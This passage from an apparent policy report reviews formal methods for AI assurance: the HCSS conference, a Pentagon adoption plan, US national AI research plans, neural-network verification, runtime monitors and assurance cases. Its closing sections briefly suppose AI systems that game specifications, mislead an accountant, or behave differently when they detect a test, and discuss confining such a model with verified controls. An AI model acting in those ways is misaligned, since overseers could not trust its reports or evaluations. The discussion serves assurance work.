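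*Securing Edge AI in Contested Environments* (Multerer, 2026) describes a formally verified kernel that isolates an AI system on a device such as a drone from attackers and limits it to actions that someone has authorized. Military systems need an official authorization to operate, and an update traditionally invalidates it. Multerer argues that if the kernel provably confines the AI, developers could replace the model without invalidating the authorization. This is the HACMS idea with an AI model in place of the camera application. The kernel would protect the rest of the drone from a bad model, but the model could still choose the wrong target from among the permitted ones. Officials would also have to accept Multerer's argument before developers could skip reauthorization.

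### Certifiers and buyers

The Software Certification Consortium, which meets just after the conference, is more useful than the conference to people who approve systems for use. Industry researchers, regulators and academics formed it in 2007 to study how to certify products that contain a lot of software, and to recommend better processes and standards. Its 2026 meeting was on May 14 and 15 at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in Rockville, Maryland.

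The agenda from the Software Certification Consortium (2026) includes long discussion periods, and 6 of its 11 talks have AI or AI agents in the title. Kim Wasson of the aircraft company Joby Aviation spoke on what approval should involve when engineers use language models to develop aircraft software. Mats Heimdahl of the University of Minnesota asked whether automation leads to a loss of "collateral validation". The phrase presumably means that engineers happen to notice mistakes in the requirements while doing the work by hand. If so, this is a serious worry for anyone who wants AI to write both the code and the proof, because a proof cannot reveal that the specification was wrong. A regulator at such a meeting can learn what evidence companies will soon submit and warn them if it will be inadequate.

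The Trusted Computing Center of Excellence Summit took place on the same two days, so nobody could attend both in full. The conference's programs list the summit but don't describe it, so its value to buyers is hard to judge.

In *Provable Security*, a talk at the conference, Shull (2026) presented the Pentagon's draft plan for getting formal methods into ordinary weapons and software programs. The Senate Armed Services Committee had directed the department to write the plan. Shull, who leads the Pentagon's work on advanced computing and software, blamed slow adoption on a shortage of experts, the difficulty of fitting the tools into existing development work, and policies that do nothing to reward their use. Another cause Shull gave was the belief that the methods always cost too much, which the department considers a misconception.

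The most practical part of the plan is a ladder of five things that a contract could require:

1. A description of the system's architecture, which a tool extracts from the software itself.
2. A description of every valid input at every interface.
3. A certificate of memory safety.
4. Models of the system, with proofs of stated properties.
5. A full specification of correct behavior, with proofs of security against defined threats.

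A program office could start near the bottom and move up only as far as the risk justifies. This fits the evidence from HACMS and PDF readers, where narrow properties were affordable and useful. It also gives a contracting officer an alternative to requiring "use formal methods", which no one could enforce.

### From a talk to a working system

Tracing any deployment to the conference is difficult. Shull counts more than 20 cases in which DARPA's formal methods work moved into military acquisition programs, but credits years of development at DARPA and does not mention the conference. Shull also cites a 2025 Pentagon assessment of a product whose developers used formal methods. The assessment found benefits for cost, quality and schedule, but Shull's slides give no figures. Amazon had commercial reasons to build Zelkova and Cedar regardless of the conference.

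The personal connections are easier to see. Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Ray Richards, who wrote the history of HACMS, all helped run the 2016 conference. June Andronick spoke there about verifying the operating system that ran the HACMS quadcopter's flight control software, and has since joined the steering group. A Galois researcher presented proofs about Amazon's encryption software in 2017, and by 2022 an Amazon employee, Lee Pike, was co-chair, according to HCSS's *Program Agenda*. Two decades of such contact very likely helped some projects find money, staff or users, but these examples don't show how many would have failed to find them otherwise.

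These connections also limit what an outsider can learn from the program, because many of the people who choose the talks work for organizations that give them. Galois had two people on the 2026 steering group besides Dodds, and its staff presented 5STARS and took part in three of the 20 posters. Agency priorities also shape the themes. In the 2026 call, the organizers asked for work on "weird networks", hidden channels that let people communicate without being noticed, and named two DARPA programs on the subject. The conference then had talks and posters on it, at least one from a DARPA-funded project. A theme at HCSS may therefore reflect what an agency has already decided to fund, and its popularity there is weak evidence of wider demand.

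The conference also includes people who raise doubts or face practical constraints. Dodds, who co-chaired it in 2026 and will do so again in 2027, argues that most software has no specification to prove. General Motors and Collins Aerospace, which have to ship products, present alongside the researchers. Shull came to Annapolis to ask what the Pentagon's plan was missing, including which existing policies get in the way. If the final strategy changes in response, that would be the clearest case yet of the conference affecting what the government buys.

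## What the national AI plans ask for, and how far assurance methods reach

The National Science and Technology Council, the White House body above NITRD, has published three plans for federal AI research: *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), an update under the same title (2019) and the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). In all three, Strategy 4 is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. The plans set overall priorities for federal research but let each agency choose its own projects, so they do not commit any agency to fund the work they call for.

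### What changed between the plans

In 2019 the council kept the earlier text of Strategy 4 and added to it, so the middle column below lists only the additions. In 2023 it rewrote the strategy.

| | 2016 | Added in 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | New methods for both, and systems that diagnose and repair themselves | Formal verification, and checks throughout a system's life | Formal methods, and ways to check both the parts of a large system and the whole |
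| Trust | Systems that users can see into, audit and take back control of | Safety measures that people can understand | Mostly moved to the strategy on human-AI collaboration |
| Explainability | Systems that can explain their results | A warning that complexity makes explanation harder | Mostly moved to the strategy on ethics and society |
| Security | Defenses against tampering with training data, algorithms and inputs | Provable robustness against whole classes of attackers | Protection for the tools that developers use to build AI |
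| Long-term safety | Self-monitoring, confinement, learning of users' values, and values that provably resist self-modification | Containment methods that keep up with AI's abilities | More research on existential risk and specification gaming |

The council's 2016 plan named no technique for verifying AI. Its example was a NASA program that learns what normal sensor readings look like and flags unusual ones. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 testing the program on a C-130 transport plane and, according to the plan, soon saved ten times as much through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays. Such monitoring is useful, but it can't establish that a system meets a specification.

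The 2019 plan went much further, calling for techniques including formal verification to establish that an AI system "does exactly what it is supposed to do and no more". That would require a complete specification, which most ordinary software lacks. The 2023 plan more realistically aimed to use formal methods to "characterize boundaries of behavior". Such limits can be provable even where nobody can define correct behavior, as with PDF readers. The council also asked how much testing is enough for a system that behaves unpredictably or that nobody can fully explain, but did not propose an answer.

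The 2016 plan, the oldest, is the most specific about long-term safety. In it, the council considered AI that might rewrite its own software and listed the four lines of research in the table. The 2023 plan names the dangers more directly, including existential risk and specification gaming, in which an AI system meets a numerical target without doing the task that people wanted. But Strategy 4 no longer includes the list of research, and the council wrote only that these risks are hard to quantify and need more research.

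The council's measures of progress are weak too. For 2023 they include money spent, scholarships awarded, programs shared between agencies, and the number of federally supported places to test AI. Agencies could improve on every measure without making any AI system safer. NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* sorts agencies' work by strategy, but its key messages cover the breadth of the research and its breakthroughs, not whether agencies had met the safety goals.

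### A shared subject without a formal link

Strategy 4 does not mention HCSS, CNPS, cyber-physical systems or assured autonomy in any of the three plans, so its only link to the group is a shared subject. The council came closest to an explicit link in a footnote to the 2016 plan, where it noted that several NITRD groups touched on AI. It recommended that NITRD consider a new AI group that would coordinate with the existing ones.

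The agencies represented among the plans' writers changed over time. A NITRD task force led by Lynne Parker of NSF and Jason Matheny of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity wrote the first plan. Its members included Steven Knox of the NSA and John Launchbury of DARPA, who also helped run the HCSS conference that year. NITRD's new AI working group led the 2019 update, and none of the 22 people on its writing team came from the NSA, DARPA or NASA. The 2023 plan lists 27 writers, of whom ten worked at NIST, one at NASA and none at the NSA or DARPA.

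The plans thus covered formal methods more fully even as the two agencies most closely tied to HCSS stopped helping to write them. The ideas probably reached the later writers through the wider research community. The lack of a formal link may help explain an omission in 2019, when the council listed three recent research programs under Strategy 4, all of them on attacks against AI, but left out DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, which was already under way.

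### The replacement plan

In April 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for public comments on how to rewrite the 2023 plan. *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, said the "forthcoming" replacement should prioritize interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), control and robustness. It also proposed a DARPA-led program on the same three subjects.

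The replacement plan had probably not appeared by May 2026, since the National Science and Technology Council's NITRD supplement that month tied its explanation of AI spending to the Action Plan. It is uncertain whether the new plan came out between then and December 2026.

The supplement's summary of the AI category gives some idea of current priorities. It follows the old plans' strategies almost in order, from basic research to standards, but it omits ethics and society and lists "security and resilience" instead of "safety and security".

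The supplement also divides work on safe AI among three budget categories. Interpretability and controllability fall under AI, assured autonomy under CNPS, and robot safety under Intelligent Robotics and Autonomous Systems. A project on a delivery robot with a learned vision system could fit any of the three, so spending on safe AI is as hard to total as spending on assurance.

### Why learned components are harder to assure

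A learned component is software whose behavior comes from training on examples. It is usually a neural network, a long calculation that depends on thousands to billions of numbers called weights. Programmers can use ordinary methods to verify the code that does the arithmetic. Proving something useful about the weights is much harder, for three reasons.

The first is the specification. Developers train a network to spot pedestrians because nobody can write a rule for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Without such a rule, they can check the network only against more examples.

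Engineers also can't list every possible input. A gray image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10^24,082 possible versions. A solver doesn't have to try each one, but it needs a formula that defines the set, and there is no known formula for "every image of a wet road at dusk".

Finally, retraining can change nearly all the weights at once. When ordinary code changes, engineers can often repair the old proof, but a proof about one set of weights gives no assurance about the next. If a system keeps learning after release, its behavior can drift from what the engineers checked.

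### Proving limits on a neural network

Engineers can still prove narrow properties. For example, suppose a tiny network turns a number x, between 0 and 2, into a brake command. One neuron outputs x. Another outputs x - 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The command is the first output minus the second, and engineers want to prove that it never exceeds 1.

A tool that tracks only ranges puts the first output between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. Those ranges allow a command as high as 2, so the tool can't prove the property. A solver splits the problem at x = 1, where the second neuron switches on. The command is x up to that point, so it is at most 1, and it is x - (x - 1) = 1 beyond it. The property therefore holds for every allowed input.

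Each neuron of the second kind can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce about 2 × 10^90 cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, analyzed networks of this size from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Their solver ruled out most cases without examining them one by one, proved some safety properties, and found inputs that violated others.

Those networks took five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds, so the researchers could write properties in terms of physical quantities. When the input is a camera image, engineers can usually prove only that small changes to a particular photograph won't change the network's answer. That proof doesn't cover other scenes, and the vehicle will never see exactly that one again.

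### Guarding the network with a monitor

In 2019 the council suggested borrowing from safety engineering, which already had ways to plan for machines that behave incorrectly. In one such method, runtime assurance, engineers leave the complex controller unverified and add a simple, verified monitor. If the controller brings the system near an unsafe state, the monitor switches control to a simple, verified backup.

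Suppose a vehicle travels at 20 m/s, its brakes respond after 0.5 seconds, and it then slows by 5 m/s every second. It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay and 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m while braking, so the monitor must brake by the time an obstacle is 50 m away. A proof of this rule doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so developers can retrain that controller without redoing the proof.

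The proof assumes that the sensor never overstates the distance to the obstacle. Suppose the sensor reads 51 m when the true distance is 43 m. The monitor does not trigger braking until the reading falls to 50 m, when the obstacle is 42 m away. The vehicle travels 10 m before the brakes respond, which leaves 32 m to slow down, and it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s (32 km/h). The proof is still valid, because it shows that the vehicle stops only under that assumption.

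Engineers could allow for an 8 m error by braking at a reading of 58 m, though this would cause more needless stops. They would then have to show that the error never exceeds 8 m, but if the sensor relies on a neural network, they can usually only test it. If they see no larger error in 3,000 independent trials, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of such errors is below about one in 1,000. At ten readings a second, that still allows one such error every 100 seconds, and the figure applies only to roads like those in the trials. The calculation also assumes a certain braking force. On a slippery road that halves this force, braking alone would take 80 m.

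DARPA's Assured Autonomy program funded research on this kind of protection for vehicles with learned parts. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, Amundson et al., 2020) describes one demonstration, in which a neural network used camera images to help an aircraft taxi. The team added several different monitors around the network and used formal methods to generate the most critical components. The design followed an industry standard for limiting the behavior of complex aircraft systems and kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network.

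Using different kinds of monitor addresses the weakness in the braking example, since one faulty sensor is less likely to make them all wrong. The demonstration is good evidence that the design can work, but much weaker evidence of how often the monitors would miss a fault the team had not anticipated.

NASA's open-source tool Copilot makes such monitors easier to build. It turns a precisely written rule into a small C program that checks the rule while a system runs, using a fixed amount of memory. An engineer still has to find the right rule and a safe backup. An aircraft in flight can't stop the way a car usually can, so its backup has to be able to fly the plane.

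Automatic backups matter because human oversight is not a dependable substitute. The 2023 plan cites early research showing that a "human in the loop" does not always catch errors, even though having one can make a system look safer.

### Putting the evidence together

An assurance case is a structured argument that leads from evidence to a safety claim. For the braking vehicle, the top claim might be that it will not hit a stationary obstacle on dry roads at up to 20 m/s. Four smaller claims would support it:

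- The monitor brakes at the right reading, which engineers can prove.
- The brakes respond within 0.5 seconds, which they can measure and partly prove.
- The vehicle slows by at least 5 m/s every second, which they can test on a track.
- The sensor never overstates the distance by more than the allowed margin, for which they have only statistics.

Laid out this way, the argument is clearly no stronger than the sensor data. A regulator could ask for more trials, a second kind of sensor or a lower speed limit, but more work on the proof would add almost nothing.

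An assurance case can also give false confidence, because the people who write it usually want approval. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. In an official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and did not identify the dangers it should have. Its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An assurance case is therefore most useful when someone independent has the time and authority to challenge it.

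### General-purpose AI models

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, have no single task and accept almost any text. Researchers disagree about how useful proofs can be for assuring these models.

The first argument for proofs is that they can cover the software around the model. Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle its invoices. The agent can't pay anyone directly, so it sends each request to a small program that rejects payments above $500 or to unknown accounts. Engineers can prove that every payment passes through this program and that the program enforces both rules. They can treat the model as an attacker, as the HACMS red team treated the quadcopter's Linux partition, so the proof would still hold if the model were retrained or even if it tried to cheat.

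*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious approach that combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks an AI system against both. If this worked, engineers could prove things about an action's consequences as well as about the software that carries it out.

Critics reply that the most important properties have no specification. Proving that a model is honest, for example, would require defining which answers are honest for every possible question. Nobody knows how to write that definition, which would have to account for misleading answers that are literally true and probably also for what the model itself represents as true. The invoice agent could obey both payment rules and still mislead the company's accountant about why a bill was due.

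An early version of this difficulty appears in the 2016 plan, which mentions, among designs for ethical AI, a monitor that would assess whether each of an AI system's actions was legal or ethical. The design has the same structure as runtime assurance, but a small program that can check a rule like "brake at 50 m" can't check whether a system is following the rule "act ethically".

The problem remains even with a world model, because the model has to be accurate. The braking example needed only a distance, a speed, a delay and a braking rate, and one wrong reading caused a crash. A model that predicted how people would respond to an AI system's advice would need far more information, much of which nobody can measure. AI may soon write most of the proofs, but they will still depend on facts about the world that a proof can't establish.

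The critics are right that, at least for now, proofs cannot settle whether a model is honest or what most of its effects on people will be. But proofs can still prevent some serious harms, as the supporters argue, and a hard limit on payments is valuable whatever the model's motives. An agent that can only read invoices is easier to secure than one that can pay them, but it is also less useful, and companies will want to grant more access as models improve.

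For honesty and similar properties, researchers have to rely on interpretability, testing and monitoring models in use. These methods can provide strong evidence of a problem but can't prove that none exists, particularly if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. In the 2023 plan, the council asked for "appropriate metrics for goal alignment", or ways to measure whether a system pursues the goals people intended. Measuring these properties is less ambitious than proving them, but more realistic.
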